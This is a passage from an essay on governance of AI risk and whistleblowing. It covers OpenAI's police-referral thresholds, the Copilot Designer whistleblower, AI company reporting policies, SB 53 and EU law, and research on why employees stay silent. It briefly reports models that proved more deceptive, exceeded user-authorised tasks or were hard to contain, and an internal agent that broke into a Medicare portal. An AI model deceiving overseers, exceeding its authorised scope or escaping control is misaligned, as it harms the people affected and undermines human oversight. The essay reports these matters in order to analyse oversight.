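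Police visits can also do harm. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* relays a later Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI staff from several departments met in the summer of 2025 to discuss about ten cases and work out when to call the police. The investigators wanted to refer far more than the usual 15 to 30 cases a year. The legal team, reportedly echoing Altman, wanted more privacy for users, and the company said unannounced police visits can distress young people and their families.

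In one of the cases, a Texas teenager role-played a school shooting with ChatGPT and uploaded photos with a gun and a map of the school. Leaders decided against contacting the authorities, and employees know of no violence by the teenager since. Whether or not an attack follows, the outcome alone doesn't prove whether such a decision was reasonable when leaders made it.

A little algebra shows what a threshold commits a company to. Let p be the chance that a user will attack, q the chance that a report would prevent the attack, H the harm of an attack and C the harm of one report, including its share of the damage to other users' trust. Reporting is worthwhile if

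p × q × H > C, or p > C / (q × H).

Suppose reporting a user who would otherwise attack prevents the attack a third of the time. A company that reports only users who are at least 10% likely to attack is acting as if one attack were 30 times as bad as one report, because 1 / (0.1 × ⅓) = 30. Someone who thinks an attack is 10,000 times as bad should report users who are at least 0.03% likely to attack. At that probability, police would contact about 10,000 people for each attack they prevented, and most would be harmless.

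Nobody knows p or q well, and reasonable people will disagree about H and C. But choosing between a threshold of 30 and one of 10,000 means deciding how much risk to accept and who should bear it, so the choice belongs with the board, like the hospital group's limit on missed emergencies. Investigators can then apply the threshold to individual accounts. If the same managers set the threshold and hear the disputes, they can raise it a little each time a case is inconvenient, perhaps without noticing.

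Requiring a danger to be "imminent" is harder to defend than requiring it to be "credible". A therapist who decides that a danger isn't yet imminent can reassess it at next week's appointment. Once OpenAI banned the account, it could observe the user only through a system for catching returning users, which failed. A company that plans to stop monitoring a user should ask whether the danger is likely to become serious afterwards.

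It is also unclear whether a report would have saved anyone. According to SFist's *ChatGPT Has Now Been Used In Two High-Profile, Violent Attacks* (2026), local police had already visited the home over mental health concerns and temporarily removed guns. A report might have added little to what they knew, or it might have led them to keep the guns they had removed. Infobae reports that OpenAI also says none of the user's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

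Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, thinks the police should judge whether a threat is credible, and suggests that AI companies report suspicious users as banks report suspicious payments. This would take the decision away from people with a commercial interest in it. Police can also check facts that a company can't see, such as whether there are guns in the house. But American financial institutions file millions of suspicious payment reports a year, and a police force that received chat logs on that scale would need to do its own triage and set a threshold for it.

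### What changed afterwards

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, so that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI refers the case. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. O'Leary wrote that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

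O'Leary wrote 16 days after the attack that OpenAI had brought in experts to refine the criteria "several months ago", so at least some of the work probably came before the attack. Global News asked when the changes took effect and reported no answer. If the new criteria were in force before 10 February, OpenAI for some time had both the user's conversations on file and a rule under which it would have reported the user, but had not applied the rule to those conversations.

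This is why a company should reopen recent refusals when it changes its criteria. The old cases are already written up, and there may not be many. If OpenAI had refused ten times as many cases as it referred, it would have had 150 to 300 from the past year, which a few investigators could reread in a week or two. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, made a similar request in March, asking OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether to send it to the RCMP (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

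Altman apologised to the town in a letter dated 23 April for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*). The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) noted that the new commitments were voluntary and that Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats.

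OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to a 30 October company post described in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). At that pace OpenAI would make over 800 a year, at least 25 times the old rate. OpenAI gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rise comes from the lower threshold and how much from better detection or more users. Nobody can say whether the new threshold is too low without knowing how many of the referrals led the police to a real danger.

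### A concern that nobody decided

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, had trouble getting a decision on a concern he raised. In late 2023 he was testing Microsoft's image generator, Copilot Designer, though he did not work on the product, and found that it produced violent and sexualised pictures in response to harmless requests. When he reported the problem, Microsoft sent him to OpenAI, whose DALL-E 3 model the generator used.

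Jones then published an open letter asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. He took the letter down after Microsoft's lawyers told him to, and later wrote that they had never explained why. He wrote to members of Congress in January 2024, and to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection regulator, in March. According to CNBC, Jones had asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, or at least to add warnings and change the rating of the app, which was rated as suitable for everyone.

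Microsoft said it had investigated Jones's earlier report about DALL-E 3 and found that his techniques did not get past its own safety filters. It also said it had proper internal channels for such concerns. But within days of CNBC's story, it began blocking some of the requests Jones had described. Microsoft may already have been working on this, but the timing suggests that publicity helped.

Jones's main request was to withdraw the tool or label it differently, which needed a decision from someone with the authority to do either. Microsoft and OpenAI could each hold the other responsible, because Microsoft's product used OpenAI's model. A contract between customer and supplier can prevent this by requiring whoever offers the product to the public to decide whether to withdraw it, and to give the person who raised the concern a written answer by a fixed date. Microsoft might still have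 refused, but Jones would have known the reason and could have taken a narrower complaint to the board.

### Disputes about models that are not yet public

A company can settle some disputes in advance by agreeing on a test. On 28 September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

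The public reports don't show whether Jain made the decision or recommended it, or whether anybody argued for release. A written standard helps in either case, because an executive who wants to release a model that failed it must argue openly for an exception. Otherwise, the safety team has to prove that the model is dangerous. The decision was also easier than the one about the Tumbler Ridge account, since OpenAI could repeat its tests and a postponed release can go ahead later. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

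A release test does not address models that a company already uses internally. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. According to Axios, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

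OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Anthropic seems right about internal models, because the agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal was one.

A report that "many employees" object does not show how many do, and people who talk to journalists may not be typical of their colleagues. Even if all staff objected, they would have to say which decision they dispute, because a company decides separately whether to train a model, whether to let its own staff and agents use it, and whether to sell it. One engineer may oppose release but accept internal use, while another may think training should already have stopped. If someone has the right to stop a release but nobody has the right to stop training, the second engineer can only try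 to persuade the chief executive. Each decision therefore needs a named person who makes it, a test agreed beforehand and a route for appeal.

### The hospital group's decision record

The hospital group can record the dispute over patients over 80 on one page. Garrity writes down the facts that both sides accept, and each side approves the sentence giving its own view. Filling in the rest of the page before the meeting also shows what information is missing. Here, nobody had asked whether nurses rank these patients better than the system does. Another quarter of the same data would not have answered that, but Kavita Rao, the analyst, can find out from old records in a few weeks.

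| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Should nurses at all three hospitals rank patients over 80 without the system? |
| Raised by | Dr Hughes, 14 September |
| Who decides | The quality committee. Peter Ames signs |
| Facts both sides accept | Last quarter, 4 of 850 patients over 80 with a 4 or 5 were missed emergencies, against 10 of 7,650 younger patients |
| For the change | Dr Hughes and Fiona Garrity: "The system underrates very old patients, and more of them will come to harm while we wait." |
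| Against the change | Ruth Palmer: "Four cases are too few, and nurses may miss just as many." |
| What happened while the question was open | Nothing changed, because nobody clearly had the right to act alone. From today, anyone who may stop the system may also stop part of it |
| Decision, 8 October | Yes, from 12 October until 16 November |
| Whom the committee overruled, and why | Palmer. Five weeks of ranking by hand costs about 40 hours of nursing time, and waiting a quarter could mean about three more missed emergencies |
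| What the committee refused | Dr Hughes's request to make the change permanent. Nobody has yet shown that nurses do better |
| Evidence to collect | Rao mixes the past year's missed emergencies among over-80s with 200 other arrival records. Two nurses from outside the group rank them all without knowing the outcomes. Rao reports by 9 November |
| What reopens the decision early | The median wait for patients over 80 rises by more than 10 minutes; the supplier changes how the system treats age; a patient over 80 collapses after a nurse's ranking of 4 or 5 |
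| If nobody acts by 16 November | Nurses go on ranking these patients by hand until the committee decides |
| Appeal | To the full board by 15 October. Members of the quality committee do not vote |
| Closing the loop | Ames phones Dr Hughes and Palmer on 8 October. Garrity posts this page in every staff room the next day |

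## Opening a protected channel

At one of the group's three hospitals, Dr Nowak's order to stop recording overruled rankings is still in force. A nurse who thinks the order is dangerous would normally tell the shift leader, who would tell Nowak. The nurse could phone Fiona Garrity's patient safety office instead. But only six nurses work the night shift, and if Garrity asked about the order the next morning, Nowak could probably guess who had called.

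The ordinary reporting line also fails when a manager hears a concern and does nothing. Managers rarely say they are ignoring a concern, so the group needs a rule for when one counts as ignored. For example, a nurse might be allowed to treat a concern as ignored after 14 days without an answer. A nurse whose concern is about a manager shouldn't have to wait, or raise it with that manager first.

Getting an unwelcome answer to a concern is different from getting no answer. The quality committee refused Dr Hughes's request for a permanent change for patients over 80, but it gave a reason, and Hughes could appeal to the full board. Hughes therefore doesn't need a protected channel to argue the point again, but would need one if Ruth Palmer had kept data from the committee or threatened Hughes's job over the dispute.

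### The parts of a channel

Anyone who works with the system should be able to use the channel, including agency nurses, the supplier's engineers and people who have left. Agency nurses need a specific promise, because the group can punish them without dismissing them, by no longer booking them.

The channel should accept any concern that the system, or the way people run it, could harm patients, break the law or break the group's own rules. The nurse shouldn't have to work out which rule Nowak's order breaks.

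An outside company should run the reporting website, so that a nurse can write from home and get a random password for logging in again. The second visit matters because first reports usually leave something out. If the nurse writes only "they want us to hide the overrides", the investigator needs to ask who gave the order and when, and the nurse needs a way to reply without giving a name.

Software can hide the nurse's name, but the details in the report can still identify the nurse. If Nowak gave the order to six people, the nurse is one of six suspects. The investigator can lower the risk by starting from something anyone could have noticed, such as last quarter's sudden drop in near misses at Nowak's hospital. That drop is reason enough to check the records at all three hospitals and find the order that way.

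Denise Wray, the head of internal audit, is the best person to investigate, because she reports to the board's audit committee and not to Palmer. Garrity would understand the concern faster, but some reports will be about Garrity. Wray can borrow a senior nurse from another hospital group for clinical questions. The first question on the form should be who must not see the report, and the software should then keep it from that person. If that person is Wray, the report should go to the chair of the audit committee.

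The group could promise a reply within two working days, an update every 30 days and an outcome within 90 days. These deadlines are too long for an emergency, so the form should tell anyone who sees a patient in danger to use the urgent procedure. Every quarter, Wray would give the audit committee each report and her response to it, and give the quality committee a summary. A notice in every staff room should show the hospital regulator's phone number and state that nobody needs permission to call it.

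### OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies

OpenAI published its first policy on raising concerns in October 2024. A few months earlier, the public had learned that the company made departing employees sign non-disparagement agreements to keep shares they had already earned, a rule it has since removed, according to the technology news site The Information. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, replaced the original three-page policy with a 13-page one.

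Anthropic's policy is narrower. It covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who report problems from inside AI companies, describes the first public version, from December 2025, in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Anthropic gave its staff a revised version in February 2026 and published it on 24 March (Anthropic, 2026).

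Several of the Anthropic entries below come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which scores companies' whistleblowing systems on 29 features.

| Clause | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services. Contractors should tell their own employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI's employees or is an emergency | Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it protects current and former employees, contractors, research partners, suppliers and people who help a reporter |
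| What counts | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. A separate, unpublished policy covers other misconduct |
| Informal talks | The preferred way to settle safety concerns | Welcome, but they do not count as reports |
| Anonymity | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes, with two-way messages |
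| Who looks into it | Misconduct: an investigation team, typically from compliance, employee relations or security. Safety: the compliance team and subject experts, in a review that is expressly not a formal investigation | The Responsible Scaling Officer, by default |
| Deadlines | Misconduct: acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days. Safety: none, but the compliance team reports back when its review ends | The institute found none |
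| Route to the board | Misconduct: OpenAI may tell the audit committee. Safety: the concern may go up to the board's safety committee | The board gets quarterly updates |
| Reporting outside | Staff may go to any authority at any time without telling OpenAI | Staff may go to authorities. The institute found no protection for going to the press |
| Appeal | None | The institute found none |

OpenAI's procedures for reporting misconduct and safety concerns overlap. Intentionally breaching a safety policy is misconduct, but OpenAI lists failure to follow its Preparedness Framework, the rules for its most dangerous models, as an example of a safety concern. Suppose an engineer reports that a colleague skipped a test the framework requires. If the colleague did it on purpose, the report is about misconduct and the engineer should hear back within 30 days, but if the colleague forgot, it may count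 as a safety concern, which has no deadline. The engineer usually can't know which it was, so OpenAI would do better to apply the same deadlines to both procedures.

The difficulty under Anthropic's policy is knowing which version of the rules to compare events with. Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) twice in April 2026 and again in May and July, and it is now at version 3.4. Someone who reports a step missed in June needs to know what the policy required then. An engineer who thinks the policy is too weak has no breach to report. Anthropic (2026) lists two other channels in its Transparency Hub: a forum for suggesting safety improvements and an emergency system for harmful uses of its services. The forum seems the right place for that engineer.

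The reporting policies change less often. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026 and still listed OpenAI's January version. Anthropic's update log, which the company last updated on 26 May, showed nothing newer than the March posting.

The institute's scores for the two companies are close, at 5.7 out of 10 for Anthropic and 5.4 for OpenAI. They should be closer, because the institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way messages, although OpenAI's policy offers them. Full marks on that item would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6.

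### What Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published

The other large American developers have published much less. In the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a collection of company survey answers, Google DeepMind pointed to Google's public code of conduct and said that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. The company still scores 5.6 in the 2026 index because the institute counts survey answers as well as published documents, but employees can't rely on survey answers and outsiders can't check them.

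Meta keeps its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy private and summarises it in a public code of conduct. It told the institute that it was preparing a procedure for reporting breaches of its AI safety framework, and that every report would eventually reach the chief AI officer, the director of alignment and risk, and an internal governance team. Meta would need an exception for reports about the chief AI officer or the director.

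Meta's treatment of a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, also shows why people should read their contracts before they speak publicly. According to the Future of Life Institute, an emergency arbitration ruling forbids her to disparage the company or promote her memoir about it, with a $50,000 fine for each breach. Meta had relied on an agreement she signed when she left. Publishing a book is different from reporting to a regulator, but an employee who has signed a similar agreement may not be sure whether it restricts both.

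xAI has no public policy. In its 2025 answers it said that its private one covers only breaches of the law and has no deadlines, and that it protects outside reports only if they go to a competent regulator. xAI has signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which gives publishing a whistleblower policy as an example of good practice. Since this is only an example, xAI isn't necessarily breaking the code.

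### What California requires

California's SB 53 goes further than either published policy in some respects. Large frontier developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must give staff an anonymous way to report catastrophic risks and breaches of the law, and must give the person who made a report monthly updates. Every quarter, they must pass the reports and their responses to the company's officers and directors, but an officer or director accused in a report doesn't receive that report. In practice, someone other than the accused officer's assistant has to prepare a second set of board papers.

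AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company, but finds no commitment in it to monthly updates, quarterly reports or a separate route for cases involving senior leaders. The law's requirements apply whether or not the policy repeats them, and OpenAI may already meet them all, but a worried employee is more likely to read the policy than the statute. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that staff may report to a board member or committee, which would let them bypass senior leaders, but the policy includes neither in its examples of recipients.

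SB 53 and California's older labour law together protect two groups of whistleblowers. Any employee may report a breach of the law, and breaches now include a developer's false statements about catastrophic risk and failure to follow its own published safety framework. "Covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, may also report a serious danger that breaks no law. The Institute for Law & AI points out that nobody knows how large this second group is. It could include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team.

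A narrow reading would also weaken anonymity. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees, of whom 80 are covered, and a report mentions a test result that one in 20 employees has seen, both across the company and among those covered. The report could have come from any of 200 people if every employee can use the channel, but from only four if the channel is limited to covered employees. The law doesn't expressly forbid companies to look for the author. OpenAI's policy doesn't limit its anonymous line to covered employees, and AIWI recommends that other companies also avoid this limit.

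SB 53 doesn't protect contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. It also doesn't protect outside organisations that evaluate models. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that a contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but few people would want to risk their contract to find out. Companies can protect contractors themselves by promising in the contract not to end it, or refuse to renew it, because of a report.

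The law's definition of catastrophic risk has drawn the most detailed criticism. A covered employee who reports a danger that breaks no law must have reasonable cause to believe that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also arise in one of a few listed ways, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The list leaves out cyberattacks that a person directs a model to carry out, however large. The institute objects that engineers can rarely estimate casualties from a new kind of risk, and that the wording suggests a danger to 49 people isn't worth reporting.

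There is a case for some threshold, because almost any engineer could describe how a general-purpose model might hurt somebody, and protecting every such prediction might turn ordinary arguments about design into legal disputes. But a threshold of 50 is hard to defend when New York's general whistleblower law protects people who report a danger to even one person. The high threshold does less harm than it might, because reports of lawbreaking have no minimum number of victims. For example, an engineer may be able to show that the company skipped a test it had publicly promised to run, even without evidence that the model might kill 51 people.

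The penalty for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $10,000 about every ten and a half minutes. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that the fine won't deter anyone, but adds that an employee can sue for damages and ask a court to order the company to stop retaliating. Once the employee has shown that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove that it would have acted the same way without the report. A lawsuit probably worries a company more than the fine does, but it is a poor substitute for a fine because the employee has to start it, often while out of work.

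The institute also found a gap between two standards in the law. A covered employee may use the anonymous channel in "good faith", but can claim protection from retaliation only with "reasonable cause to believe" that the report was true. Suppose an engineer misreads a chart, honestly concludes that a model is deceiving its monitors, and reports it. The engineer has used the channel properly, but if a manager works out who wrote the report and demotes the engineer, a court may decide that a careful person wouldn't have misread the chart. The engineer would then have no claim under SB 53.

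In its defence, the stricter standard of "reasonable cause" doesn't require the employee to be right, and the institute itself calls it friendly to whistleblowers. OpenAI's policy leaves it unclear whether the engineer with the chart is protected, because it defines good faith as a reasonable belief and bad faith as raising something known to be false, and the engineer fits neither definition. A company can easily do better by promising to punish only people who knew their report was false.

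### The EU, the ISO standard and the American bill

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects more kinds of people than SB 53. It covers contractors, job applicants, suppliers, shareholders and former staff, along with colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation over a report. Employers with at least 50 workers must run an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. Workers may also report directly to the authorities.

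According to the EU appendix to OpenAI's policy, the directive can protect someone who goes to the press if the authorities or the employer failed to act in time, if the public is in imminent danger, or if going to an authority would probably lead to retaliation or the loss of evidence. SB 53 has no such provision. California is stricter on anonymity, however, because the directive lets each EU country decide whether employers must accept anonymous reports.

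Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the directive to reports of breaches of the Act, and has applied since 2 August 2026. Before then, someone reporting a breach was protected only if it also fell under a subject the directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection. Article 87 has no casualty threshold, but it does require a breach, so it doesn't protect a worker who reports that a lawful model is dangerous. In practice there may be a breach to report, because the Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a provider that ignores a danger may have failed to do so.

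Control A.3.3 of the voluntary ISO/IEC 42001 standard calls for a process for reporting concerns about an organisation's role in an AI system, throughout the system's life. The accompanying guidance recommends confidentiality or anonymity, access for contractors, qualified investigators with real powers, and protection from reprisals. It also calls for a timely response but sets no deadline. An organisation may leave out a control if it can justify doing so. Anthropic holds a certificate under the standard, and the hospital group could hold one too. A certificate is some evidence that a reporting process exists, but employees deciding whether to trust the process will also want to know who reads the reports.

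The United States has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. A bipartisan group in Congress introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and cover reports that a company had failed to respond to a substantial danger to public safety, even if the company had broken no law. The bill had not become law by 27 January 2026, when AIWI published its assessment of OpenAI's policy. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

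Until Congress acts, American workers depend on state laws and on federal laws written for other purposes. AIWI warns, for example, about the Supreme Court's *Digital Realty* decision, which held that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Someone who tells only the company's compliance team has no claim under that law. A policy that encourages staff to report internally first could therefore cause them to lose a protection they don't know about.

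The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. This is a reasonable objection to public disclosure, because a trade secret can't be made secret again once it is published. It is a weaker objection to reports made to a regulator, which can keep documents confidential. Anthropic did publicly endorse SB 53, which includes whistleblower protections, in September 2025.

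### Who investigates, and who hears an appeal

AIWI mainly questions whether the compliance team in OpenAI's policy is independent of the legal department, the personnel department and senior executives. The earlier version of the policy relied heavily on the legal team, and AIWI quotes a warning from the National Whistleblower Center that company lawyers must act in the company's interest, not the whistleblower's. Moving the work to the compliance team helps, but the policy doesn't specify who appoints that team's head or sets their pay.

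Anthropic's arrangement raises the same doubt more strongly, because the Responsible Scaling Officer helps run the policy and also investigates breaches of it. When AIWI reviewed the first version, the officer was Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. Reports about Kaplan's conduct went to Anthropic's president, another founder.

An outsider, however, might not understand the report. Judging whether a team tested a model properly requires knowing the tests, and the people who know them best usually work on them. The Future of Life Institute's scores reflect this trade-off between expertise and impartiality. It gave Anthropic full marks for the expertise and resources of its investigators but only 5 out of 10 for an impartial recipient. OpenAI got 5 and 3 on the same measures.

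A company can handle reports with both independence and technical knowledge if one person decides and another advises. The person who decides should report to the board and have no part in building or releasing models. The adviser should know the technical work but come from a different project or from outside the company. This takes some time, since the person who decides has to learn enough to ask good questions, but that person can then handle reports about anyone.

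Neither company offers an appeal. That may be reasonable for technical questions, because a concern that has been rejected twice would probably be rejected again. OpenAI warns staff that it may not resolve every concern to their complete satisfaction. An appeal about how a report was handled is easier to justify. A board member could check in an hour or two whether the investigator spoke to the right people, read the records and had no stake in the result. If the investigation fails any of these checks, someone else should repeat it.

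AIWI also points out that the promises in a company's policy don't usually give employees rights they can enforce in court. Most American technology workers have contracts that let the company dismiss them at any time, and a policy doesn't automatically override the contract. AIWI therefore advises people with a serious concern to see an independent lawyer before they report it internally. The hospital group could reduce the need for that advice by writing its ban on retaliation into its employment contracts and its agreement with the nursing agency.

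### Disagreements that belong in a meeting

Most safety concerns in an AI company aren't accusations of wrongdoing. For example, two engineers may disagree about whether a test underestimates what a model can do. OpenAI argues that staff should normally settle such questions in research, product and launch discussions, because answering them requires a lot of context.

Most technical disputes seem better handled outside the protected channel. A compliance officer who received one would have to ask the experts, who are probably the people already arguing about it. An anonymous report would make this harder, since its author couldn't explain the calculation in person. A formal investigation can also make a colleague's honest judgement look like an offence, and people who fear that may stop writing down their doubts.

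If 3,000 technical staff each took one serious disagreement a year to the protected channel, investigators would receive about 12 reports every working day. A report of a faked test result could wait weeks among them.

But a discussion only helps the people who take part in it. OpenAI asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether it came from good intentions, sound reasoning and informed debate, which an engineer who wasn't there has no way to tell.

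OpenAI's review of safety concerns has a related weakness. It is meant to check whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. It would catch a manager who hid a test result from the safety team, but it might miss a bad decision by well-informed people. If the managers who reportedly decided against calling the police in the Tumbler Ridge case had the authority to decide and had read the conversations, a review like this might have found nothing to correct, unless the board had already set a threshold to compare the decision with.

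A company can keep technical disagreements in ordinary meetings and still protect the people who are overruled. Whoever makes the decision should explain it in writing by an agreed date. The protected channel should then be open to anyone who gets no answer, learns that the decision-maker didn't see important evidence, or is treated worse for speaking up.

Staff also need to know when a conversation has become a report. Anthropic lets employees ask informally about a possible breach without starting an investigation, which should encourage people who are unsure. But an engineer could leave such a conversation thinking the company is now investigating, while the Responsible Scaling Officer thinks the engineer only wanted advice. California law may protect the engineer whatever the company calls the conversation, because it covers what employees tell a person with authority over them. But it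 doesn't require anyone to investigate. The officer can prevent the misunderstanding by asking "Do you want me to treat this as a report?" before the engineer leaves, and writing down the answer.

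## Why operators stay silent and what helps them speak

The six nurses on Dr Nowak's night shift can now go to a shift leader, the patient safety office or an anonymous website to report the order to stop recording overruled rankings, but all of them may still say nothing. Some may fear Nowak, some may expect reporting to change nothing, and one or two may see nothing wrong with the order. The group needs to know which reasons apply, because an anonymous website will help a frightened nurse but not one who reported three faults last year and never heard back.

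### What people keep from their bosses

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in finance, consulting, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise something important with their bosses, and only about half were generally comfortable raising problems. The topics they most often avoided were the performance of a colleague or boss (37.5%) and problems in how the organisation worked (35%). A fifth had kept quiet about an ethics or fairness issue.

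Most interviewees gave more than one reason for staying silent. They feared a label such as "troublemaker" (30%), damage to relationships they needed for their work (27.5%), retaliation such as a lost job or promotion (22.5%) and harm to others (20%). A quarter thought that speaking up would change nothing. The label worried them because colleagues might stop trusting a "troublemaker" and leave them out of discussions, until the person could no longer do the job well. A ban on retaliation does little about this, since no policy can make colleagues share what they hear informally.

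These percentages are rough. The interviewees were part-time business students at one university who volunteered for a study of speaking to superiors, and only one more person cited futility than retaliation (ten versus nine). The 85% includes anyone who had kept quiet even once.

*Sounds of Silence*, a short version of a theory Morrison and Milliken published in 2000, tries to explain why whole organisations go quiet. The theory starts with managers who dislike criticism from below and assume that staff are self-interested and that senior management knows best. Such managers ask few questions and treat objections as resistance to change. Staff discuss this with each other and stop objecting, and the managers take the silence for agreement. Staff can also overestimate the danger of speaking up. If someone disagrees with a decision and then misses a promotion for an unrelated reason, colleagues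 may conclude that the disagreement caused it.

The theory is plausible, but the article doesn't test it. The interviews offer some support, because 26 of the 34 people who had kept quiet believed that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. This matters for anyone who hopes that somebody will eventually speak up. If each of Nowak's six nurses had an independent 20% chance of reporting the order, the chance that at least one would report it is about 74% (1 − 0.8⁶). But if all six watched Nowak humiliate the last person who complained, their decisions aren't independent, and the chance may be close to zero.

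### Fear and futility

Suppose a nurse values getting Nowak's order withdrawn at 100 points. Speaking up has a downside of 10 points, 1 for time and effort and 9 for worry about Nowak's reaction. If the nurse sees a 4% chance of success, the expected benefit is only 4 points, so the nurse stays quiet. A channel that removed all the worry would cut the downside to 1 point, and the nurse would speak. But if the nurse sees a 0.5% chance of success, the expected benefit is half a point, and the nurse would stay quiet even with that channel.

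People don't really calculate like this, and Milliken and colleagues point out that frightened people tend to overestimate danger. Still, research supports the distinction. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) found that how much people speak up is more closely related to their belief that they can make a difference, while how much they hold back is more closely related to their sense of safety. UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice* points out that an employee who offers an idea may be withholding others. For example, a nurse who reports every broken printer may never mention Nowak.

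Some of the fear comes from beliefs about speaking up that people take for granted, rather than from rules the hospital wrote. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) report four studies of these beliefs. They interviewed staff at a large corporation, ran a survey to check whether the same beliefs existed elsewhere, and then built and tested questionnaires for five of the beliefs. The beliefs helped predict silence even after accounting for other known factors. The table uses the five categories as the website Agility Visual lists them, and its other two columns apply them to the hospital group.

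| Belief | What a nurse might think | What the group can do |
|---|---|---|
| People take criticism of something they helped create personally | "Dr Nowak argued for this system, so I would be criticising Dr Nowak" | Have the patient safety office collect comments on the rankings |
| You need solid data or a solution | "The rankings look odd, but I can't say why" | Ask for doubts without explanations, and let Kavita Rao look for the cause |
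| Don't go over the boss's head | "If Ruth Palmer hears this from me, my shift leader looks bad" | Send every log entry to the shift leader and the safety office at the same time |
| Don't embarrass the boss in public | "I can't say this in a staff meeting" | Have the shift leader ask each nurse privately before the meeting |
| Speaking up harms your career | "I want the day shift next year" | Have somebody outside the department check the rosters and appraisals of nurses who reported concerns |

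A friendlier manager may not be enough to change these beliefs. Glassenberg (2012), in *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, measured them in four organisations and found that teammates did not tend to share them, which suggests that people bring them from earlier jobs or from school. The beliefs still predicted who withheld information. The group therefore has to contradict each belief specifically, and repeat this for every new nurse.

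### When staff keep quiet and when leaders don't listen

Researchers who study failing software projects call the reluctance to pass on bad news the "mum effect". In *Blowing the Whistle*, Keil (1998) interviewed 42 information systems auditors about troubled projects and asked roughly 30 of them about reporting bad news. In an earlier survey, auditors had agreed fairly strongly (4.13 on a 5-point scale) that detecting and reporting runaway projects was part of their role. Yet many of those Keil interviewed said they would not report them. One called doing so "probably career suicide", and another had once reported a problem and ended up unemployed.

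Project managers also write biased reports. Kelly, in *Inconvenient Truths of Project Status Reporting*, quotes a finding that software project managers do this 60% of the time, and that the bias is more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. If so, more than 40 of every 100 reports make the project look better than it is. *Biased project status reports*, a survey of 91 professionals who had worked on government systems, found more bias in projects that were large, important or poorly controlled, so leaders probably get the least reliable reports on the projects they care about most.

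Understanding the risk may not make people speak up. *The Trouble with Troubled Projects* (Petter, Randolph and colleagues, 2016) found that people who saw a project as riskier were not necessarily more likely to think someone should report its status.

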